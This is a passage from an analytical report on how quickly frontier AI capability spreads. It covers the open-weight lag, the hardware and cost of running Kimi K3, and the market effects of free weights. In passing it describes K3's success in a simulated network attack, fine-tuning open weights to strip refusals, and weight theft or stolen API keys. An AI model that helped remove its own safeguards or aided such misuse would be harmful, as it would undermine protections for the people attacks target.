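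The factor also depends on the pace of progress. If task length doubled every two months, the same four-month lag would mean a fourfold difference in task length.

### What could change the lag at AGI level

All of these measurements come from models that are probably not AGI-level, and there are reasons to think the lag could grow or shrink.

If a thief published the weights of the best closed model, the lag would fall to zero at once and stay there until someone built a better model. Distillation would reduce the lag more slowly, and it can't begin unless the developer lets outsiders use the model.

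Shared methods help followers catch up even when they have no model to copy. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, though it labels this figure speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out six and a half months later and scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one eighty-sixth as many. Some of the saving may come from distillation, and xAI may have used its computing inefficiently. But with published research and better training methods, it clearly takes much less computing to match a level of capability that another developer has already reached.

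AI-accelerated research could lengthen the lag. A company with an AGI-level model could set many copies of it to work on the next model before anyone else had matched the first. Suppose the leader starts four months ahead, and the length of the tasks each side's models can handle doubles every four months. If the copies then cut the leader's doubling time to two months while the follower's stays at four, after a year the leader's models would handle tasks 16 times as long as the follower's, and the lag would have grown to eight months.

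Followers can also use their own models for research. According to Kimi's announcement, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. But a company with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers, so a shortage of computing would hold a follower back more as AI took over more of the research. Matching Grok 4 with a fraction of its computing also does not show that a follower could do the same for every later model, particularly if the leader kept its methods secret.

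The lag could also grow because developers stop publishing weights, regardless of what they can build. Meta, whose Llama model briefly caught up with closed models in 2024, offered Muse Spark only through an API in April 2026. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI, less than three points below GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the strongest closed models of the time. Kimi K2.6, released with open weights twelve days later, scored 151.6. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the gap would have shrunk considerably without any technical advance. Only a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, publish weights for models near the frontier, so a change of policy by the Chinese government or a few companies could add many months to the lag.

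Four to eight months is a reasonable first guess for how long a closed AGI-level model would keep its lead if its developer sells access and others keep publishing. Secrecy or AI-accelerated research could make the lead much longer, and theft could eliminate it.

### Absolute capability or distance from the frontier

*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States should judge Chinese AI systems by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. A system able to run a cyber campaign by itself is a threat whether or not a better one exists. CNAS adds that policy based on rankings makes people complacent when the lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

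For misuse, this is mostly right. A criminal needs a model good enough for the job, and a stronger closed model doesn't make the weaker one less useful to him. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and it would have done so whatever the American models scored. The argument also works for ordinary business, where open models have become useful while still trailing closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1, released in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

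The argument is weaker where people compete directly. If defenders get a model that finds software flaws months before attackers do, they can repair some of those flaws first, so the danger from a public model depends partly on how much better the defenders' model is. The simulated network had no active defenders, so K3's success there is a poor guide to how it would perform against a protected company. Rival armies and companies also care about relative strength, almost by definition.

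The lag matters even to someone who cares only about absolute capability, because it indicates when a dangerous ability will become public. If a closed model first shows the ability in January, a four-month lag gives defenders until May and an eight-month lag until September. Testing after an open release leaves far less time. CNAS wants the US government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese release, and complains that earlier assessments came weeks or months late. The joint test of Kimi K3 took seven days, leaving four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights.

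## What it takes to run a copied model

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, anyone with a large enough drive could download them, but very few people could run the model. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* expected cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer it at scale. Running a model requires loading its weights onto specialised processors, called accelerators, and paying to keep them on. The number of accelerators limits how many copies can run at once.

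### Fitting the model into memory

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 896 blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of them. According to the model card, 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights are used for each token. The selection changes from one token to the next, so all the experts must stay in fast memory. The design greatly reduces the amount of calculation but not the amount of memory needed, which is why Bloomberg's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors* predicted that the model would support demand for memory chips.

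Kimi K3's published file is 1.56 terabytes, according to the hosting company Featherless. One of Nvidia's B200 accelerators has 192 gigabytes of memory, so eight hold 1.54 terabytes, slightly too little for the file. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of an open-source program for running models, therefore gives 16 B200s as the minimum. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300s also work because each has more memory, but the model barely fits.

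A standard language model stores numbers for each earlier token in every layer, so its working memory grows with the length of the text. Of K3's 93 layers, only 24 do this, and the other 69 keep a summary of fixed size. This makes its limit of a million tokens practical, but a long document still takes up memory that could have served another user.

Hardware recommendations for Kimi K3 vary widely because some people only want the model to run, while others want to serve many users efficiently. *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?* (Raymond, 2026) suggests 12 to 16 of Nvidia's older H200s, for a total of 100 to 200 million yen (very roughly $1 million). That is unrealistic for an individual but feasible for a company or research institute. Nvidia's guide for K3 uses 32 H200s for a single installation. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, which would cost over 17 million yuan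 (about $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts, according to *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026).

Few homes could draw 45 kilowatts around the clock, but the electricity is cheap compared with the chips. Running at full load all year would take about 394,000 kilowatt-hours, which at ten cents each would cost about $39,000, less than 2 per cent of the price of the hardware.

### Speed

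To produce one token, a processor has to read all the weights used to compute it. For K3, that is 104 billion weights at half a byte each, or 52 gigabytes. The speed of a single stream of text therefore can't exceed the memory's bandwidth divided by 52 gigabytes. Featherless applies this to a server that keeps the weights in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than an accelerator's. With a bandwidth of 576 gigabytes a second, the limit is 11 tokens a second, and the real speed would be well below that. This is fast enough for an overnight job but too slow for an agent, which may have to take hundreds of steps in a row.

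Accelerators read their memory much faster and can use each read to serve several requests at once. Adding users raises a machine's total output but slows each user's answer. The vLLM project measured 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Adding a small model that guesses the next few tokens, which K3 then checks in a single pass, raised the speed to 370.

SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* compares chips running coding-agent work at 50 tokens a second per user. In August 2026, a B300 processed 6,083 tokens a second in total, at 10 cents per million tokens. GB300s, which come in linked racks of 72, each processed 8,047 tokens a second, at 8 cents per million. An owner who can buy whole racks therefore gets about a third more tokens per second from each chip.

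### How many copies each owner could run

SemiAnalysis's figure of 6,083 counts the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. A coding agent reads much more than it writes, so dividing 6,083 by 50 gives far too many copies per chip (more than 120).

A test by the hardware vendor OpenZeka is a better guide. The company sent 64 requests at once to a server with eight B300s, which produced about 1,800 tokens a second, or 28 per request. The test used very short texts, so a server would support fewer agents if each had a long document or program in memory. When the cloud company CoreWeave tested K3 with long texts, performance on the older GB200 chips dropped sharply beyond 16 simultaneous sessions, while GB300s could sustain twice as many. These tests don't give an exact number of copies per server, but 30 is a reasonable guess for agent work, and 64 is optimistic. The newer K3.1 Pro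 has the same file size, according to Spheron, so the estimate should roughly apply to it too.

SemiAnalysis' speed and cost figures imply a price of about $2.20 an hour for each B300. This price comes from a model of large cloud companies' costs, so a small customer would pay more. The table assumes a small group pays double.

"Small group" can describe many kinds of attacker. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes six attributes for describing attackers, including money, infrastructure and organisation. The table varies only the number of chips. The chip counts for the company and the state are round assumptions, since neither would necessarily devote all its chips to one model.

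| Owner | B300s assumed | Copies at 30 per server | Copies at 64 per server | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 8 | 30 | 64 | $0.3 million |
| Large company | 10,000 | about 38,000 | 80,000 | $190 million |
| State | 1,000,000 | about 3.8 million | 8 million | $19 billion |

Copies can work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee. If each one worked as fast as a person, the small group's server would do the work of about 125 people, and the state's chips would do the work of almost 16 million. K3 is probably not AGI-level, and an AGI-level model might be much larger or smaller. If it used twice as many weights for each token, the same chips would run roughly half as many copies. The ratio of one owner's copies to another's would stay the same, because it depends only on how many chips each has.

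At the small group's price, a copy costs about $1.17 an hour, or just over $9 for an eight-hour shift. At 50 tokens a second, it would write 1.44 million tokens in that time. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, according to 快刀青衣, so the same output through its API would cost about $22, plus input charges. Renting a server saves money only if the group can keep it busy.

### Longer reasoning and more agents

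What a model can do also depends on how much computing power its owner uses for each task. Kimi K3 always writes out reasoning before it answers, and the user can set the effort to low, high or max. All the scores on its model card come from the max setting. Someone short of chips can run the same weights at a lower setting, but should not expect the same results. Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* similarly argues that most consumers will not experience K3's frontier abilities even though its weights are free.

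Repeated attempts are another way to turn computing into ability. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

British and American testers had K3 attempt a simulated network attack ten times, and it completed the whole attack once. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 65 per cent in ten attempts and 96 per cent in thirty, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model may make the same mistake every time. A failed attempt can also alert the target.

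Running many copies of a model and keeping the best result is most useful when success is easy to check. An owner can have a hundred copies write a program and keep a version that passes its tests, but someone has to judge which of a hundred legal strategies is best. Solaiman and colleagues note that developers sometimes combine many calls to a weaker model to match a stronger one, but that research has found limits to this approach.

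The inference budget matters much less to someone who needs a single success. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had solved a difficult security task for roughly $1,000 per result, which would rent the small group's server for a little over a day. A small group short of chips could still complete one such task, though not a hundred thousand at the same time.

### Cheaper computing and who benefits from it

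All these costs are falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of this. They analyse the cost of training, and write the performance *p* that an investment of *i* dollars can buy as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

The function fₕ converts dollars into arithmetic operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function fₐ converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it, which is the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given investment also buys better performance, which is the performance effect.

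Suppose a large developer, an ordinary company and an individual each have a fixed budget. As training gets cheaper, the developer reaches a new ability first, followed by the company and eventually the individual. By then, the developer has moved on to something better. The performance effect keeps the largest investor ahead, whereas with the access effect alone we would expect everyone to end up equal.

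The length of the wait depends on how much less compute the follower has. If the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of *g* each year, a follower with 1/*R* of the leader's compute gets there log *R* / log *g* years later. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for the same capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a follower with 1/36 of the leader's compute would be two years behind, and one with 1/1,000 would be almost four years behind. This assumes that the follower learns the improved methods as soon as the leader does, which is optimistic when developers keep them secret.

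Publishing the weights removes this wait, since followers no longer have to train the model. But they still have to run it, and the same two effects apply to the cost of doing so. As inference gets cheaper, more people can afford to run one copy, and those who already run thousands can run many more. If inference cost a tenth as much, the small group in the table could run 300 copies for the same money, and the state could run 38 million.

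*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Someone with only an old model's weights would get part of this benefit. They would gain from cheaper chips and better software, such as the guessing method that tripled K3's speed for a single user, but not from newer models that do the same work with less computation. The study also finds that much of the progress on benchmarks came from using more expensive models, so the best capabilities may stay expensive while older ones become cheap.

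Pilz and colleagues note that smaller owners do catch up on tasks with a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model adds little. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so there's little point in paying for a better digit reader. An AGI-level model might reach a similar ceiling in routine bookkeeping. But in a lawsuit or on a stock exchange, where the aim is to beat an opponent, even a small advantage can be worth a lot. And when two sides have equally good models, the side with more chips can run more copies or run them faster.

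### When frontier ability reaches a home computer

The access effect has quickly reached consumer hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best model able to run on one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, matched the best model in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, released in late July 2025, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1, released less than eight months earlier.

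This is still Epoch AI's latest estimate for consumer hardware, and it predates models as large as K3. The gaming card could match an older frontier model because developers had built much smaller models with similar scores, but it could not have run the frontier model itself. K3's file would fill the memory of about 50 RTX 5090s, and those cards lack the fast connections between chips that such a large model needs.

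If the pattern held for AGI-level models, an individual could run one at home within about a year of the first such model. Other developers could speed this up by using the leaked or published weights to distil the large model into small ones. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model in this way in January 2025. A version with 32 billion weights scored 62 per cent on the GPQA-Diamond science test, against 75 per cent for o1, which had come out seven weeks earlier.

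The lag is probably longer than a year, though. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real work may be somewhat longer than the benchmarks suggest. A small model also stores fewer facts and may be less reliable in long jobs, and both matter a great deal for replacing a professional. One gaming card can run only a few copies at a useful speed, so someone with an AGI-level model at home would have a few assistants, while a company with the same model could have tens of thousands.

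### Running a model and improving it

Someone with enough hardware to run a model may not have enough to retrain it. During training, a computer has to store extra numbers for each weight to work out how to change it. Solaiman and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, needs 405 gigabytes of memory to load at eight bits per weight but 3.25 terabytes for full fine-tuning. At that ratio of about eight bytes per weight, K3 would need over 22 terabytes, or about 117 B200s. Methods that train only a small set of extra weights avoid most of this additional memory use, so a small group could still specialise the model or remove its refusals.

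Training a successor takes much more computing power than running a copied model. If each accelerator sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second during training, the small group's eight chips would need about 23 years to repeat a run the size of Kimi K2.5's, as estimated by Epoch AI, and nearly 2,000 years for one the size of Grok 4's. At that rate, the company's 10,000 chips could do the smaller run in a week and the larger one in about 19 months. The state's million chips could do the larger one in six days. These figures leave out failed runs and the many experiments that come before a final run.

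Holders of open weights can therefore use a model but mostly can't improve on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* considers this less frightening than what people expected in 2016. Critics of OpenAI's original plan to publish its work had imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak, so that everyone who had it could act as a leading laboratory.

An AGI-level model would weaken this distinction somewhat. Its copies could write better tools for themselves or choose better examples for fine-tuning, so a small group could get useful improvements without training a model from scratch. The group would still be unlikely to overtake a large developer, which could run far more AI researchers.

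### Rented and stolen computing

Nobody has to buy this hardware. Solaiman and colleagues point out that renting cloud computers is often easier than buying them, that malicious users can abuse the free credits that providers offer, and that people can steal someone else's API keys.

The objection is right for small jobs. At the price assumed above, eight B300s rent for about $35 an hour, or $845 a day. If a provider has the chips and accepts the customer, a group that needs K3 for a weekend can pay by credit card and avoid the purchase price of $1 million or more.

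A $300 free credit would pay for less than nine hours on such a large machine, assuming the provider let a new customer use it that way. A stolen API key gives access only to the models the provider hosts, along with any filters and logs it keeps. Someone who breaks into a company's cloud account could run their own altered copy of the weights, but the charges would appear on the company's bill. A large company might not notice one extra server for a while, but it would probably notice a thousand, which would add $845,000 a day.

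Hijacked home computers are a poor substitute for data centres because a model this large has to be spread over many machines, which must exchange data for every token. Home internet connections are far slower than data-centre networks, and even in data centres, according to vLLM, limited network bandwidth can slow each user's output when the model runs across many chips.

Renting also does not increase the world's supply of chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than capacity to produce them. A small group can easily outbid someone for eight chips, but to run as many copies as the large company in the table, it would have to find 10,000 available chips and pay about $385 million a year at the small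 customer's rate.

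## Prices and profits when equivalent models are free

A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it has. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but each answer has an inference cost. A closed developer charges more than that cost and puts the difference towards training. When an equally good model is free to download, other companies can sell access to it without paying to train it, and competition between them pushes the price down towards the cost of inference.

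### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on training, and producing a million tokens costs it $1. If *F* is the training cost, *p* the price of a million tokens and *c* the cost of producing them, the developer recovers its training cost after selling

*Q* = *F* / (*p* − *c*)

million tokens. At a price of $10, each million leaves $9, so the developer has to sell about 556 trillion tokens. If free rivals push the price down to $2, each million leaves $1, and it has to sell 5,000 trillion, nine times as many. At $1 it never recovers the training cost, whatever it sells.

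OpenRouter's head of insights, Walker, reports in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that the marketplace, which passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models, handled 164 trillion tokens a week in late September 2026. The developer in the example would need all of that traffic for about three and a half weeks at $10 per million tokens, or for more than 30 weeks at $2. The actual average price on OpenRouter was $0.14 per million, so a week's traffic brings in about $23 million for all models and hosts together, or $1.2 billion a year.

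Lower prices also attract more use. For the developer to break even at $2, its customers' total spending would have to rise from $5.6 billion to $10 billion. Use might grow enough for that. OpenRouter's average price fell by a similar proportion between January 2025 and September 2026, from $0.77 to $0.14, while weekly traffic grew about 300-fold. But models improved greatly over the same period and OpenRouter became better known, so cheaper tokens can explain only part of the growth.

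More recent spending data are less encouraging for developers. *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) cites data from Ramp, whose corporate cards and payment records cover more than 70,000 American businesses. Their spending on tokens rose 42 per cent in July 2026 but only 1.5 per cent over August and September together, even though the number of tokens they used kept rising. Two months is too short a period to establish how demand responds to price, and Ramp's customers are not the whole market.

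### How hosts compete

In the example, the developer keeps all the sales, which is unlikely once its weights are public. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) describes companies, such as Groq, Cerebras and Together AI, that specialise in running other people's open models. Since they all sell the same model, they have to compete on speed and price. Any host that charges well above its costs can expect another to undercut it.

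Walker counts each host's offer of a model separately, and finds that the number of offers handling traffic on OpenRouter rose from about 330 at the start of 2026 to 1,342. Companies headquartered in the United States serve 44 per cent of the tokens on Chinese-built models. Unless a licence requires payment, the Chinese developers earn nothing from that traffic.

Competition works less well for a very large model because few hosts have the machines to run it. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, far more than most open models cost. Vercel, which runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter, puts the price of K3 and GLM-5.2 at more than eleven times DeepSeek's rate per token in its monthly analysis, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Within days of K3's launch, Moonshot had more demand than it could serve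 and stopped accepting new subscribers for a time. When chips are short, hosts have little reason to cut prices to the cost of inference.

A leak would probably lower prices less than a deliberate release. A large hosting company that openly sold access to a stolen model would risk a lawsuit from the model's owner, so businesses in countries that enforce trade secrets might have to keep paying the developer.

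Much more money would be at stake with AGI-level models. A company with the only AGI-level model could charge nearly as much as a human professional costs, say $50 an hour. If the weights were free and the model cost as much to run as Kimi K3, about $1.17 an hour per copy for a small customer renting its own server, competing hosts could bring the price down to a dollar or two. Customers would keep nearly all of the difference. They would get some of these savings even without free weights, since several closed developers with equal models would also undercut one another, though a handful of large sellers might keep prices well above cost.

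### Two shocks on the stock market

Share prices fell after two releases of models with freely available weights, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, R1's nearest rival in reasoning. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent between 24 and 27 January. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares this with the release of Kimi K3, when Nvidia lost 4.6 per cent and other Chinese developers lost the most. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, lost 35 per cent, and MiniMax lost 17 per cent.

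Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, thinks investors learned different things from the DeepSeek and Moonshot releases. DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model very cheaply, which suggested that the world would need fewer chips. Moonshot made no such claim and priced K3 close to frontier models, so investors learned that one more company could supply a model of that quality. That hurt companies that sell little besides models. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish open models but have many other businesses, lost about 1 per cent each.

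The figures are raw price changes over a few days, and Taboga does not attribute them to the releases alone. Both changes occurred during earnings season, and the July fall also coincided with a wider drop in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

The fear about chips in January 2025 turned out to be wrong, at least for the following year. Nvidia's revenue was $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource in total after they learn to use it more efficiently. Companies also bought chips for training and for data centres built to meet expected demand, so the sales figures don't show how much of the growth came from cheaper tokens.

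### Open models have more of the traffic than of the money

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee reported that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) relays their findings that in August 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token.

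The 60 per cent may be too low for the whole economy because, as the committees point out, OpenRouter has no record of companies running open models on their own machines. It may also be too high, because a marketplace for comparing models attracts customers who are willing to switch. In July, only 6.1 per cent of businesses on Ramp that spend money on AI paid for a service that hosts open models, up from 4.5 per cent in January, according to Fortune (2026). In October, 44.8 per cent of firms on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI.

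Shares of tokens are also a poor guide to who gets the money. The Vercel figures for August come from *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026), and those for September come from an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *AI's 80% Reversal*.

| Marketplace and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
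| OpenRouter, 2025 average | about 20% | under 5% | Nagle and Yue |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | not given | Kitson |
| Vercel, September 2026 | over 71% | about 23% | Banyan Hill |
| OpenRouter, autumn 2026 | about 60% | 26% | Walker |

Based on the figures in the last row, a token from a closed model cost a little over four times as much as one from an open model. Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so its spending shares don't reflect discounts. In July it also counted only four Chinese developers as open-weight labs.

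The committees' "up to 30 times" describes the most extreme comparison. Prices per token can also be misleading, because some models use many more tokens than others to reach an answer. Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis test suite, compared with a median of 63 million. Its output tokens cost half as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Taboga reports that the whole suite cost $2,437 to run with K3 and $3,443 with Sol, a saving of only 29 per cent. The suite cost $712 with GLM-5.2, which scored several points lower.

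The average price of a token can fall even when no developer cuts its prices, because customers can switch to cheaper models. In July it fell by 13.6 per cent on Vercel's gateway, and Vercel calculates that it would have stayed level if customers had kept to the models they used in June. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian gives more weight to price cuts on the best models in explaining the decline in later months, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). Switching and price cuts would both reduce what a developer earns per token, but a closed developer can keep customers who switch to a cheaper model if it sells one itself.

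### Companies that switched

The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, one of the few known cases of a complete switch, and reportedly saved several million dollars. DoorDash's code-review system sends difficult tasks to an American frontier model and lower-level work to Kimi K2.6, and the company said the combination worked better and cost less than its earlier system, according to IANS's *American company faces China AI scrutiny*. Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen in a customer-service agent, and its chief executive called the model "fast and cheap" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*).

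Open weights let a large customer become a competitor without training a model from scratch. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, had been one of Anthropic's largest customers, but it trained its own model, Composer 2, on top of the open-weight Kimi K2.5. In 2025, Cursor and GitHub Copilot together accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion in annualised revenue.

Cursor has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops the Grok models, so Cursor may also have a commercial reason to drop the Chinese models.

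### An estimate of the savings

Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers could save by using open models more. They matched prices and usage on OpenRouter in 2025 with benchmark scores, and looked for customers who used a closed model when a cheaper open one scored higher. They calculated that switching would have saved these customers between $104 million and $146 million over the year, or 57 to 80 per cent of everything customers spent on OpenRouter. For the whole inference market, which they put at $35.1 billion, their preferred estimate of the saving is $24.8 billion a year. Other ways of scaling up the OpenRouter figures give estimates from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

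OpenRouter had just under 1 per cent of the market, so the larger figures depend on its customers being typical. The calculation leaves out chatbot subscriptions and specially tuned models. It also counts two models as equivalent if they have similar benchmark scores, and developers can tune models to benchmarks. A customer who pays more for a model with a lower score may know something about its reliability that no test measures. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this, and treat the $24.8 billion as an indication of how much customers value qualities the scores leave out.

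The estimate also keeps the price of open models fixed. If most customers had moved to them at once, hosts would have needed many more chips and might have raised their prices. By late 2026, open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens had risen from 20 to 60 per cent, so customers may already have made some of these savings.

### Why closed developers kept growing

Free models do not appear to have destroyed the market for closed ones, judging by revenues in 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, and OpenAI's passed $40 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial Times figures quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Both companies still lose money. Freedom Bunker puts OpenAI's operating loss in its latest reported quarter at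 about $13.5 billion and Anthropic's at $567 million.

The most obvious reason for the growth is that the best closed models are still better at some valuable tasks. Suppose a closed model costs $10 per job and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while an open one costs $1 and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If each failure takes $60 worth of an employee's time to repair, the average job costs $16 with the closed model and $19 with the open one, because the open model's extra failures add $12 in repairs and its lower price saves only $9. If the two models succeeded equally often, the closed one would cost $9 more per job, and buyers would need some other reason to choose it.

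In July, Anthropic took 65 per cent of the spending on Vercel's gateway with 30 per cent of the tokens, and its average price per token was 4.4 times the average for all other developers. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic took more than 80 per cent of the spending. Customers can change models on the gateway by editing one line of code, so Vercel concludes that they pay more because cheaper models can't do the work. Claude Fable 5 returned on 1 July after export controls had made it unavailable for three weeks. Its usage recovered almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month were new to it, so loyalty or habit can't explain the recovery.

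Outside such marketplaces, switching suppliers is harder. Taboga stresses that customers usually buy a whole service, and the weights are only one part of it. A coding product also includes the software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools, and handles its errors. Over time, a customer connects the product to its databases, sets permissions, and writes instructions that suit one model. It would have to redo much of this work to switch.

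Banks, hospitals and public bodies also need someone to be legally responsible. They want a contract that sets out how the supplier handles their data and who pays if something goes wrong, and downloaded weights come with no such contract. But a cloud company could host free weights and offer the same guarantees, so these customers would not have to buy from the developer of a closed model. Software companies have made money in a similar way by supporting Linux, an operating system anyone can copy.

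AGI-level weights would weaken some of these protections. Sellers could no longer charge more for better work if the free model were equivalent. A model that does a software engineer's job could rewrite the code that connects a company to its old supplier and test the new system overnight, which would make switching much cheaper. The protection from contracts and trust would last longer, because both depend on the customer being able to sue a company that has assets.

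The largest customers would probably leave first. According to Ramp, 1 per cent of companies account for 80 per cent of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. These customers have the most to save and can afford engineers to run their own models. They can also use a free model as a bargaining tool without switching to it. Freedom Bunker reports that Kharazian already finds buyers in the stronger position in contract negotiations, with the labs giving them discounts. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) raised the possibility that premium American models would become expensive niche products. If only a few tasks needed a better model than the free one, a closed developer could keep a high price per token and still lose most of its income.

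### Who would pay for the next model?

If every new model had a free equivalent the day after launch, a developer that earned its revenue by selling access could not expect to recover a $5 billion investment. The developer and its rivals would each do better to wait for someone else to train the next model, which economists call a free-rider problem. Volunteers have solved this problem for some software because thousands of programmers can each contribute a few evenings. But a training run needs thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and someone has to pay for them in advance.

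A developer may not need long to recover its training cost, though. In the example, it can charge $10 only until a free equivalent appears. To break even, it has to sell 139 trillion tokens a month if it has four months of exclusivity, or about 69 trillion a month if it has eight. If it had only one week, it would have to sell 556 trillion tokens in that week, more than three times OpenRouter's total traffic.

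A company as large as Anthropic could probably sustain itself with four months of exclusivity. At July's rate, it would take in about $21.7 billion over those four months. Assuming half of that remained after paying for inference, it would cover a $5 billion training run twice, though the company also has to pay for researchers, experiments and failed runs. A newcomer with a tenth of the sales would recover less than half the cost of the same run. Shorter exclusivity would tend to leave fewer companies able to fund a frontier model. It would also give those companies a reason to charge more at launch, spend less on each model, or keep the model private and sell what it produces.

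Companies that sell something other than models might fund models and give them away. Free models leave customers with more money for chips and cloud services. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign the July letter defending open weights, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were not. Nvidia could fund a $5 billion training run with about 1.5 per cent of a year's sales at its early 2026 revenue. Cloud companies have less reason to fund a model because their rivals could host it too, whereas Nvidia sells chips to most cloud companies.

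Nvidia also has reason to limit its support for free models. Closed developers buy enormous numbers of chips with the money they earn or raise, and Nvidia would lose orders if free models ruined them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models." To help sell chips, Nvidia already publishes its own Nemotron models, in some cases with training data and recipes. But Uren considers American open models, including Nvidia's and Meta's, "just not as good as the Chinese ones".

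Several Chinese companies give weights away for similar reasons. *China's cheap AI flood*, a report by the consultancy Sinolytics, describes their models as loss leaders for the parent companies' cloud platforms, which earn money later from computing, support and contracts. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma 2026) compares the strategy with Huawei's in telecoms, where cheap equipment created lasting dependence on a supplier. Moonshot's reasons are harder to explain this way because it has no large cloud business to promote. Investors seem to be betting on its future. Around the launch of K3, it was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $30 billion, a hundred times its annual recurring revenue.

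Developers can also charge for some uses of weights they publish. Moonshot requires large hosts of Kimi K3.1 Pro to sign a separate agreement, which could give it a share of their income. The House Homeland Security Committee sees such terms as a sign that Chinese developers have begun to profit from the dependence they created. But the more a developer charges, the less its model serves as a free alternative to closed ones.

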